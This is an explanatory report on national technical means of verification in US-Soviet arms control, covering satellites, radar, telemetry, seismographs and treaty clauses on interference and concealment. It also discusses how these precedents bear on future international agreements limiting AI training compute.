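# National technical means of verification and their role in AI arms-control agreements

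## What national technical means are, and what AI compute is

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the technical intelligence systems a state uses to check, from outside another state's territory, whether that state is complying with a treaty. They include reconnaissance satellites, radars, listening stations and seismographs. The phrase entered arms control on May 26, 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the numbers of long-range missiles.

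The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit strategic arms. Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, said in *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, an October 1971 address to the National War College, that Washington would have preferred the right to visit any facility it suspected. The Soviets had firmly refused every form of inspection that the Americans thought useful. A broad agreement therefore had to wait until the United States could check it reliably and repeatedly from outside Soviet territory. The State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* also describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

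The first successful American photographic satellite mission flew in August 1960. By 1968, intelligence analysts trusted the coverage enough to report that no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year, according to Dwayne Day's *Arms control and satellites* (The Space Review, 2022), a history based on declassified files. Verifying a numerical limit depends on being able to rule out additional missiles, because photographs of the known ones settle little if others could be somewhere else. But officers of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, complained during the negotiations that other departments were overrating the satellites' capabilities.

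### Monitoring and verification

Helms noted that "monitoring" was a more precise word than "verification" for what his agency did. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what another party is doing, while verification means judging from that evidence whether the party is complying with an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the steps from one to the other. Sensors collect data, and analysts sort it, compare sources and build a picture of the other side's forces. Officials then decide whether that picture fits the treaty's terms, a step the report describes as essentially political.

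Suppose a satellite photographs a large new excavation, and analysts conclude that it is probably a missile silo. Whether the government judges it a treaty violation depends on what the treaty counts as a launcher, how much doubt remains, and how much doubt the government will accept. A better camera can reduce the remaining doubt, but it doesn't change the treaty's definition or the government's tolerance for doubt.

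Sources define verification differently. The NRO's *USSR Countermeasures to SALT Verification and Warning*, a declassified paper from the period of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), defines it as assessing compliance. Gleason (2024), writing on space arms control for the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organization, also includes gathering information. Under the NRO paper's narrower definition, "national technical means of verification" is a slight misnomer, because the systems only monitor.

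National technical means also serve purposes other than verification. The Congressional Research Service points out that a state runs its satellites and listening posts whether or not it has signed a treaty, whereas on-site inspections happen only because a treaty provides for them. *The technology of verification* (1985), which Allan Krass wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the fullest open account from the Cold War. It calls verification the "junior partner" of military intelligence because engineers built very few of the instruments with treaties in mind. Krass had no access to secret data and worked from physical principles and civilian technology, so his performance figures are forty-year-old estimates, though the physics still holds.

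### What each system measures

**Photographic satellites** record reflected sunlight, usually from a few hundred kilometers up. An object of length *L* makes an image of length *L* × *f*/*H*, where *f* is the camera's focal length and *H* is its altitude. From 200 km, an ordinary camera with a focal length of 5 cm shrinks 4 km of ground to one millimeter of film. The Hubble Space Telescope, with a focal length of 57.6 m, would fit about 3.5 m into the same millimeter. The mirror's width also limits detail, because light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening. The smallest distinguishable detail is roughly *H* × *λ*/*D*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *D* is the mirror's diameter. For visible light and a 2.4 m mirror at 200 km, this is about 4 cm. Vibration and turbulent air make real pictures worse, and in 1985 SIPRI estimated that the smallest detail achievable in practice was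 about 10 cm.

The more detail a satellite camera captures, the less ground it covers. A camera with the Space Telescope's resolving power would photograph a strip only 800 m wide, too narrow for searching a country the size of the Soviet Union. The United States therefore flew two kinds of satellite together. CORONA photographed large areas to find things of interest, and GAMBIT, from 1963, took detailed pictures of a few of them. Both returned their film to Earth in capsules, and CORONA's pictures could take days to reach an analyst in Washington. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, was meant to combine GAMBIT's detail with CORONA's coverage. The later KH-11 transmitted its images electronically as it took them. None of these cameras could photograph the ground through cloud.

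**Infrared satellites** measure the heat that objects give off, so they work at night. Their images are much coarser than photographs because infrared wavelengths are much longer than those of visible light. SIPRI estimated that their resolution from 200 km is at best about 10 m, a hundred times coarser than that of the best photographs. They can still locate a power station or a factory by its waste heat. SIPRI suggested using them to monitor an agreement to shut down plutonium production, since the reactors warm a river or need cooling towers. Early-warning satellites, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation from 36,000 km up, use infrared to detect the hot exhaust of missile launches across almost a whole hemisphere.

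**Radar** sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Its resolution is again limited by the ratio of wavelength to antenna width. To distinguish objects 10 m apart from 200 km away, an ordinary radar with a 24 cm wavelength would need an antenna nearly 6 km across. Synthetic aperture radar avoids this by using the satellite's motion. As the satellite flies past, its small antenna bounces several hundred pulses off the same patch of ground, each from a slightly different position. A computer then combines the stored echoes as if one enormous antenna had received them. In theory, the finest detail it can resolve along the flight path is half the length of the real antenna, whatever the altitude.

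Large ground-based radars monitor missile tests. Cobra Dane, on Shemya Island in the Aleutians, could track 100 re-entry vehicles (the parts of missiles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) at a distance of 2,000 km. Analysts could use the vehicles' speeds and paths to estimate how heavy a load the missile had carried.

**Signals interception** uses ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites. A radar's emissions reveal its position and power. For arms control, the more valuable signals were telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The American Trident I missile sent 76,800 readings a second across 192 channels. An eavesdropper receives these numbers without labels. If a thermometer covers the range from 50 to 60 degrees in 256 steps, the transmitted number 50 means 51.95 degrees, but only someone who knows the range can work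 that out. Analysts had to look for patterns across many tests.

The location of receivers also matters, because the Earth's curvature hides the first part of a missile's flight from distant ones. The United States therefore relied on stations in countries around the Soviet border. It lost two of them in the Iranian revolution of 1979, and the loss became an argument in the Senate against the next arms treaty. SIPRI treats some interception of ordinary communications as legitimate national technical means and some as espionage, and remarks that no country seems anxious to discuss exactly where the line falls.

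**Seismographs** measure ground vibrations and can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometers away. The strength of the waves gives only a rough estimate of the explosion's size because it also depends on the surrounding rock. An explosion in soft, dry sediment can register 0.5 to 1.0 magnitude units lower than the same explosion in hard rock, and one inside a large cavity can look up to a hundred times smaller than it is. SIPRI judged that existing networks could reliably distinguish an explosion above about 2 kilotons in hard rock from an earthquake. It also cited newer work on high-frequency waves, which explosions produce more strongly than earthquakes do, as a reason to think that cavities were becoming useless for hiding tests. Combining seismographs also improves detection, because waves from a distant explosion reach neighboring instruments in a predictable pattern,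 unlike local noise. In theory, combining *n* instruments improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of *n*, or fivefold for 25 instruments.

**Flash detectors and air samplers** detect nuclear explosions above ground. A nuclear fireball in the atmosphere flashes twice, because its shock wave briefly makes the surrounding air opaque, and the timing of the two peaks indicates the yield. The American Vela satellites, first launched in 1963, monitored space and the atmosphere for nuclear explosions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of the same year banned tests everywhere except underground, and The Space Review describes Vela as in effect the first satellite used to verify a treaty. Air sampling is an older method. Aircraft fly through drifting air with filters that catch radioactive particles, and a laboratory works out from the mix of isotopes what kind of device produced them. In 1949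 an American B-29 flying between Alaska and Japan collected debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which the wind had carried out of Soviet airspace.

### Why the phrase has no definition

SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the same 1985 study, found no definition of national technical means in the 1972 ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement or in the three later US-Soviet treaties that used the phrase, although the negotiators had defined much less important matters in great detail.

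Helms had explained the wording seven months before the signing. He gave two reasons for keeping quiet about satellites. Some details had to stay hidden from the Soviets if the program was to remain fully effective, and the Soviets themselves did not want anyone to discuss it. Moscow knew that American satellites were photographing its territory, though not how well, and in 1970 it had launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States. But it would not explicitly agree to anything that might look like an infringement of its sovereignty. Helms therefore expected a treaty to use the phrase "national technical means of verification." Each side would know what the other meant, he said, and "we'll avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way."

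The Federation of American Scientists, in an article on the term's later decline, cites Helms's remarks as evidence that governments left the phrase undefined on purpose. That is probably right, but Helms was explaining why the treaty would use a vague phrase, which is not quite the same as why nobody then defined it. SIPRI has better evidence on why it stayed undefined. American officials feared that an incomplete list would cast doubt on every system left off it. American negotiators also reported that the Soviet Union would not recognize listening stations in third countries as legitimate, while the United States would accept no definition that excluded them. The Soviet side never gave its reasons in public.

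In mid-May 1969, six months before the talks began, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, sent a top-secret letter to the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. An accompanying paper proposed an alternative, a new, openly acknowledged satellite system whose only purpose would be to verify American and Soviet compliance. Neither government would then have to admit to its spy satellites or reveal how good they were. The paper also argued that if a secret system detected a violation, the United States could use the open one as its public grounds for a challenge.

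The administration did not take up the idea, but Day argues in The Space Review that the proposal had identified a real dilemma. The intelligence agencies wanted to hide the existence of the satellites, while Congress and the public needed to know about them to believe that anyone could verify a treaty. The euphemism hid that conflict but did not resolve it. The United States did not officially acknowledge photographing Soviet territory from space until 1978, under President Carter.

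Meanwhile, the talks came to depend on the secret satellites. In the spring of 1969, the Nixon administration canceled HEXAGON to save money. CIA officials replied that the American proposals for SALT all relied on the wide-area photographs HEXAGON would provide. This argument, together with technical doubts about a rival program, persuaded the president to restore HEXAGON.

### AI compute

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence by international agreement raise a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as an answer to how the US and Chinese governments could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. Most proposals for such agreements would limit compute, which means the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips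 supply.

Training produces an AI model. Chips process enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers house these chips in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also requires chips.

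The unit of computation for a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total is the number of chips times the speed of each times the duration. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the kind of arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Because data centers contain many different chips, analysts often express their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. An H100 and its supporting equipment need roughly one kilowatt, so a site with 100,000 H100s would draw on the order of 100 megawatts.

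A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement restricts or prohibits an activity, such as any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Compute is a more attractive target for agreements than the other ingredients of AI, mostly for practical reasons. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a disk or send it abroad in minutes. Chips are physical objects that occupy buildings and consume electricity, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. Nvidia, for example, designs the H100 but relies on a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture it. Scher and Thiergart call chips the fundamental substrate of AI development and consider their supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

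Compute is only an indirect measure of what worries governments. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for the risk a model poses, and they chose training thresholds partly because these are easier to analyze than safety itself. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models over time. Advances in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could also let several modest data centers do together what an agreement forbids a large one to do.

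As of early December 2026, no arms-control treaty limits AI compute.

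## How treaties protect satellites and forbid concealment

Drafters who want an AI agreement to protect national technical means borrow their language from nuclear treaties, and most of that language goes back to Article XII of the 1972 ABM Treaty. The article, which the Federation of American Scientists reprints in *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, has three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires each party to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law." Paragraph 2, the non-interference clause, forbids each party to interfere with the other's means as long as those operate in accordance with paragraph 1. Paragraph 3, the concealment clause, forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification by national technical means, but it does not oblige either party to change "current construction, assembly,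 conversion, or overhaul practices." The Interim Agreement repeats all three paragraphs.

### Which monitoring is lawful

The protection in paragraph 2 depends on compliance with paragraph 1. If a listening station broke international law, it would not be operating in accordance with paragraph 1, and the other side could claim a right to jam it. The treaty does not list lawful methods. A spy plane that crosses a border without permission is plainly unlawful. Cameras in orbit were probably lawful, since both countries had long been flying them, though not openly. The legal status of American listening stations in third countries was also unsettled.

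American negotiators planned to close this gap with an interpretive statement, a declaration in the negotiating record of what a clause means. According to The Space Review, the statement would have repeated paragraph 1 and added that the obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of national technical means. The Soviet delegation had agreed to remain silent when the Americans introduced it, but changed its position on February 2, 1972. If the Americans made the statement, the Soviets would now reply that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation.

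Such a reply would have spoiled the plan by putting on record that Moscow declined to endorse existing practices, when Soviet silence might have passed for consent. The American agencies disagreed about what to do next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, wanted both sides to agree to a statement that current practices were legal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement for the record, which the United States could have made alone. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement.

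The CIA's position is surprising, since it ran some of the systems at issue. It may have reasoned that a declaration defending current practices would invite questions about what those practices were. The NRO wanted its satellites to stay officially secret. But in March 1972, Major Harold Coyle, the NRO officer who followed the talks, recorded a worry that without an interpretive statement, the Soviets might later be able to challenge the satellites or the third-country ground stations.

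The agencies that wanted no statement on the legality of existing monitoring seem to have prevailed. None appears among the published declarations that accompany the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*. But during a discussion of missile-defense test ranges in May 1972, the Soviet delegation remarked that national means were enough to identify the current ones, tacitly acknowledging that each side was watching the other's ranges.

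The published declarations also exempt monitoring equipment from a limit on radars. Agreed Statement F caps the "potential" of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, at three million. Potential is average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters, so a radar that emits 10 kilowatts from a 300-square-meter antenna just reaches the cap. Radars for tracking objects in space, or for use as national technical means, may exceed it. This exemption made the limit harder to check, because a satellite can photograph an antenna's size but not its purpose.

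### What counts as interference

Both sides had reasons to want a non-interference clause. In October 1970 the Soviet Union conducted anti-satellite tests with the satellites Cosmos 373, 374 and 375. The following month, a rocket malfunction left a new American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit, and French newspapers reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no indication of this, according to The Space Review, but the reports made NATO worry that the coming agreement would contain no specific ban on interference. By the end of the negotiating round in December 1970, the Americans had noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability" and an implied understanding that neither side would interfere.

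Article XII does not define interference. Shooting down a satellite, jamming its radio link or blinding its camera with a laser would qualify on any ordinary reading. Testing an anti-satellite weapon against one's own target is harder to classify. The Space Review raises the question without answering it, but the treaty's wording suggests that such a test is not interference. When the negotiators wanted to ban testing, they said so explicitly. Article V forbids the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, but Article XII has no comparable language on anti-satellite weapons.

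Calling a weapon designed to destroy protected satellites a violation stretches the word "interfere" to cover a threat. Such a weapon arguably undermines the promise to leave the satellites alone, which is a good reason to negotiate a ban on it. The case for a violation would be stronger if debris from a test struck an American satellite. Even then, the Soviets could have called the damage unintended, and Article XIII assigned questions of "unintended interference" to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which the two governments discussed compliance.

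The clause also covers only the means of "the other Party," so it does not protect a third country's satellites. The wording does not settle whether images a government buys from a private satellite company come from its own national technical means, a question that had no practical importance in 1972.

### What counts as concealment

The concealment clause bans only the deliberate hiding of items that the treaty limits. It also exempts current practices, even those that hide limited items. A shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could continue, but a new roof over a yard that had worked in the open for years would raise suspicion. In effect, the exemption made the practices of 1972 a baseline, so a government that alleged a breach needed old photographs as well as new ones to show that a practice had changed.

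Ordinary practice could also hide a real violation. A few months after the signing, Major General Lew Allen, who headed the NRO's West Coast office, considered how the United States might detect a missile-defense interceptor that the Soviets were passing off as an anti-aircraft missile. He wrote that the Soviets could withhold its telemetry "with no opportunity to protest," because operational tests of anti-aircraft missiles often used none. The missing telemetry would therefore not have looked like deliberate concealment.

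### How later treaties changed the clauses

Later treaties kept the non-interference clause almost unchanged. They revised the ban on concealment several times, and some added rules on telemetry.

| Treaty | Bans interference | Bans concealment | Telemetry rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Yes | If deliberate | None | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Yes | If deliberate | None | Expired in 1977 |
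| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Yes | No | None | Probably in force |
| SALT II (1979) | Yes | If deliberate | No denial of data that impedes verification | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Yes | Yes | None | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | Yes | Yes | None | Russia withdrew in 2023; NATO members suspended it |
| START I (1991) | Yes | Yes | Open broadcast of test data, with exceptions | Expired in 2009 |
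| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Yes | No | None | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | Yes | Yes | Exchange of data on an agreed number of launches | Expired on February 5, 2026 |

SALT II, the 1979 successor to the Interim Agreement, repeated the three paragraphs in its Article XV and added several clarifications, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' published text. One defines deliberate concealment as measures a party carries out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which adds little except an emphasis on intention. Another applies the ban to missile tests, including attempts to hide which launcher a missile belongs with. A third forbids shelters over missile silos if they impede verification. The treaty also let either side raise "unintended impeding of verification" in the Standing Consultative Commission, so a government could object to a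 new roof, for example, without having to prove why it was built.

As a compromise, SALT II let each party encrypt its missile test data except when withholding the data would impede verification of the treaty. The party testing a missile knew what each channel measured, but the party monitoring the test might know only that some channels were unreadable. To show that encryption had broken the rule, the monitoring party therefore had to argue that data it could not read were relevant to verification. The unreadable channels might carry acceleration data, which could bear on the weight of the missile's load, which SALT II limited. They might also carry the temperature of an electronics compartment, which might bear on nothing in the treaty.

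The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. Article XII, as given in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, drops the word "deliberate" from the concealment clause, so an accuser no longer had to prove intent. But the article exempts cover and concealment within a deployment area that is part of normal training, maintenance and operations, including shelters that protect missiles from the weather. Parties were therefore likely to argue about which practices were normal at a base instead of what was intended.

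The INF Treaty also added a cooperative measure for bases housing road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 km, which the treaty did not ban. Within six hours of a request, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at the chosen base and move the missiles and launchers into the open. They had to stay there until twelve hours after the request so that satellites could photograph them. Each side could make six requests a year, for at most three years. The article has no telemetry rule, which was largely unnecessary because the treaty prohibited flight tests of the missiles it eliminated.

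The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) had the strictest telemetry rules. Its Article X required each party to broadcast all telemetry from its missile flight tests and, with limited exceptions, prohibited encryption, jamming and other ways of denying the other side access. The testing side also had to hand over recordings and information for interpreting them, so analysts no longer had to work out from patterns alone what each channel measured.

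New START, signed in 2010, relaxed the rules on telemetry considerably. Article IX, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides for an exchange of telemetry "on a parity basis," but only by mutual agreement, including on the amount. It does not ban encryption. Telemetry was less important for verification than it had been under SALT II because New START's main limits were on the numbers of missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads, and none depended on how well a missile flew.

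Article X of New START bans interference with national technical means and any concealment that impedes verification, including at test ranges. It exempts cover and concealment at ICBM bases, a large exception for a treaty about ICBMs. Article XI partly made up for this by giving inspectors access to those bases to check how many missiles and warheads were there. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, so in its final years the treaty still allowed concealment at the bases without the inspections its negotiators had expected.

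### What remains after New START

New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. Washington and Moscow extended it by the full five in February 2021. Two years later, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding data, notifications, inspections and telemetry. It argued that the treaty required telemetry exchanges only for an agreed number of launches, and that Russia had refused to meet to agree on that number. None of these countermeasures affected Article X, and Washington declared that it would fulfill its other obligations, so in the American view the bans on interference and concealment still applied.

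New START's rules protecting satellites and forbidding concealment ended with the rest of the treaty on February 5, 2026. Russia's foreign ministry had announced the night before that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty, according to the Star Tribune's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. The American delegation told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on February 6 that the treaty had expired.

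Informal restraint has not replaced the lost clauses. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's central numerical limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not responded when the treaty expired. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. That commitment concerns numbers of weapons, and a government could keep it while jamming the satellites that count them.

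The missing promise not to interfere with satellites could matter most in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite now detects interference or can no longer see, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. The false reports of 1970 are a mild example of people mistaking a malfunction for interference. A non-interference clause gives each side some reason to consider an accident first, though it cannot prevent that mistake. The Council lists a renewed promise among the priorities for American negotiators.

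Negotiations on a replacement had not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reports that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but she mentions no new treaty.

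DeCamp also writes that no nuclear arms-control treaties remain in effect between the United States and Russia. That probably overlooks the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Michael Krepon, who surveyed these clauses for the Stimson Center in 2010, found the language on lawful use and non-interference in its Article II. The treaty renews every five years unless one party gives notice at least six months before the period ends, and neither appears to have done so. If that is right, the treaty's non-interference clause still binds both countries.

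The clause is a weak substitute for New START's because it protects only the means a party uses to verify the limit on nuclear tests, such as seismographs and satellites that photograph test sites. Many of those satellites also photograph missile bases, so destroying one would still violate the clause. But if Russia used a laser to dazzle an American satellite only while the satellite was passing over a missile base, Russia could argue that it had not disturbed the verification of nuclear testing. The treaty also does not ban concealment.

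Krepon warned in 2010 that if the Senate rejected New START, the legal protection of monitoring satellites would rest on this treaty and two others that Moscow might leave. The Senate approved New START, but the protection is now weaker than in that scenario. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Russia left the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty in 2023.

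### Have only bilateral treaties used these clauses?

An agreement on AI might have many more than two parties, so it matters whether multilateral treaties have included these clauses. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) searched an Alva Myrdal Centre database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty that protected national technical means would be novel.

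Two multilateral treaties from the same period contradict this count. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy equipment on both sides of the Cold War. Its Article XV entitles each state to use "national or multinational technical means of verification" and forbids the others to interfere with them. It also bans concealment that impedes verification by those means, except in normal training, maintenance or operations. The word "multinational" extends the protection to systems that several states operate together.

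The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, also has a non-interference clause. Article IV lets states use information from national technical means obtained in keeping with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. It forbids interference with those means or with the treaty's own verification system, though states may still protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. Article IV has no general ban on concealment from national technical means.

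Krepon's survey also identified non-interference provisions in both treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not list the treaties behind their counts, so the discrepancy could come from which treaties the database includes or how its compilers classified the clauses. Their broader observation is sound, since most known clauses come from agreements between Washington and Moscow, but "novel" is too strong a word for a multilateral version.

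Neither treaty is fully in effect. Russia suspended its participation in the European treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which NATO members suspended the treaty too. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 and that the United States is not currently pursuing ratification.

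Rusten notes that China, Russia and the United States, as signatories, must still refrain from acts contrary to the test-ban treaty's object and purpose. That duty clearly covers a nuclear explosion, but it is debatable whether it also covers jamming a satellite used to detect one. The European treaty is the better precedent for a multilateral AI agreement because it contained both clauses and was in force for years among about thirty states.

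## Which weapons limits could be checked from outside

Clauses on interference and concealment protect sensors, but they are useful only if the sensors can detect what the treaty limits. American officials therefore compared possible limits with what their satellites, radars and listening stations could measure. In July 1969, four months before SALT began, the White House created a Verification Panel to judge what the United States could monitor under an agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII* documents the panel's first meetings.

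The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later stated as a general rule that limits on the quality of weapons are usually harder to verify than limits on their number. William Harris quoted the rule in *Breakout*, a top-secret Rand Corporation draft from about 1976. He concluded that negotiators are tempted to choose limits they can verify, even when other features of the weapons matter more to the strategic balance.

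### Why SALT I counted launchers

A limit on warheads would have been the most direct, because warheads are what make a nuclear missile dangerous. But they sit under the missile's nose cone, inside a silo with a heavy lid, so counting them would have required inspections that Moscow refused. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* gives this as the reason for counting launchers instead.

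A state can store missiles in any building long enough to hold them, but silos are much harder to hide. Workers spend months digging and lining each one in the open, and a finished silo can't be moved. Photographs taken a few months apart would probably show a new silo before it held a missile. The Interim Agreement therefore barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972.

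Counting launchers also made reductions easier to check. When the Reagan administration proposed cutting the number of missiles, the Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that a country might remove missiles but keep their silos, then secretly put missiles back. Satellite photographs would show the same closed lids either way, whereas destroying a silo leaves visible evidence. In about 1976, the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted 59 older Soviet launchers whose destruction was complete or nearly complete, and found work under way at sites with 49 more.

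A submarine at sea is very hard to find, but only a few shipyards could build one, and each one spent months in the open there while workers fitted it out. The hatches over its missile tubes were visible from above. The Interim Agreement limited both the submarines and the tubes.

Missile defenses needed large radars that took years to build. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one for its capital and one for a field of ICBMs, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. To check that limit, analysts only had to spot any site beyond the number allowed. Electromagnetic Systems Laboratories, an NRO contractor, concluded in 1970 that photographic satellites would be the first to detect new sites, while satellites that intercepted signals would be more useful for detecting improvements,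 such as a new type of radar.

SALT I placed few limits on missile quality. A country could modernize its missiles as long as it did not enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, a change that photographs could reveal. But Robert Perry pointed out in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that a missile's size reveals little about its accuracy or whether it carries several warheads. A country that replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with the American Minuteman III, which carried up to three, could gain 200 warheads without building any new silos.

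Perry, an analyst at Rand, also considered the limits that the Carter administration proposed to Moscow in March 1977. The table below gives his judgments on those and on one related limit. The reasons for the entries on launchers, tests and mobile missiles are partly inferred from how the sensors work.

| Limit | Verifiable from outside? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of strategic launchers | Yes | Most launchers are fixed or come from known shipyards |
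| Ban on new silos | Yes | Construction is visible |
| Number of ICBM flight tests a year | Yes | Radars and listening stations detect launches |
| Total ban on land-mobile ICBMs | Possibly | One clear sighting would prove a violation |
| Numerical limit on land-mobile ICBMs | Unlikely | Observers can't know how many they have missed |
| Number of missiles with multiple warheads | No | The nose cone hides the warheads |
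| Maximum range of cruise missiles | No | About 15 to 20 cm of extra fuselage could hold enough fuel to double the range |
| Assurances that the Soviet Backfire bomber would not have an intercontinental role | No | The bomber would need only tanker aircraft and crew training |

### How many satellites a treaty needed

The United States checked limits on launchers by using CORONA, and later HEXAGON, to search for new sites and GAMBIT to look repeatedly at known ones. GAMBIT's close-ups let analysts calculate details such as a missile's range or a bomber's load.

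In October 1969, the NRO estimated how many additional satellites several possible treaties would require, according to a declassified memorandum cited in The Space Review. It already planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year, and in the worst case it would need six of each. For both satellites, the additional demand came largely from weapons that could move. The extra HEXAGONs would help photograph built-up areas twice every six months in search of missile defenses on mobile launchers, and the extra GAMBITs would provide "bi-monthly" coverage of naval weapons.

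The extra missions would cost $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. These are probably annual figures, because the NRO averaged over five years. If so, each extra HEXAGON mission would cost about $48 million and each extra GAMBIT mission about $24 million. The NRO would also have to launch three to six small signals satellites a year instead of two, for another $8 million to $28 million.

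NRO officers thought that the negotiators expected too much of the agency's systems. In January 1971, one wrote that Major Coyle, the NRO's representative in the verification group, needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence" about them. The next month, Coyle complained that "other agencies have been speaking for the NRO" on what it could verify. The NRO asked for a formal role as a consultant so that it could correct them.

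The officers had some reason to worry. In October 1969, Captain John Meceda, who reported to the NRO on the group's meetings, had noticed that the group's summary report called for a limit on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. The report had no indication of how anyone could verify such a limit.

The optimists were closer to the truth, however, about numbers of launchers. In April 1972, the NRO simulated missions through 1975, assuming that launch rates would not rise, and found that treaty monitoring might sometimes affect coverage of other targets. Launch rates then fell. The NRO launched three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, two a year in 1974 and 1975, and one a year after that. GAMBIT missions fell from four in 1972 to two in 1975.

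The Space Review infers that the satellites had become good enough to verify the treaty with fewer launches. That seems right, especially since later HEXAGONs stayed in orbit much longer than the first ones. But SALT I was an easy test because it mostly limited large, fixed objects.

### What telemetry revealed about a missile

Throw-weight includes the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other devices for penetrating missile defenses. A photograph can't show it directly. Analysts could estimate it from intercepted telemetry if they could work out which channel carried which measurement.

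Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on a missile under power measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass, or *a* = *F*/*m*. Suppose analysts estimate the last stage's thrust at 200,000 newtons from its fuel burn rate and exhaust speed. If the accelerometer reads 50 meters per second squared just before the engine stops, the remaining mass is 4,000 kg. Subtracting 1,000 kg for the empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 3,000 kg. If the true thrust is 10 percent higher, the throw-weight is 3,400 kg, about 13 percent more than the estimate.

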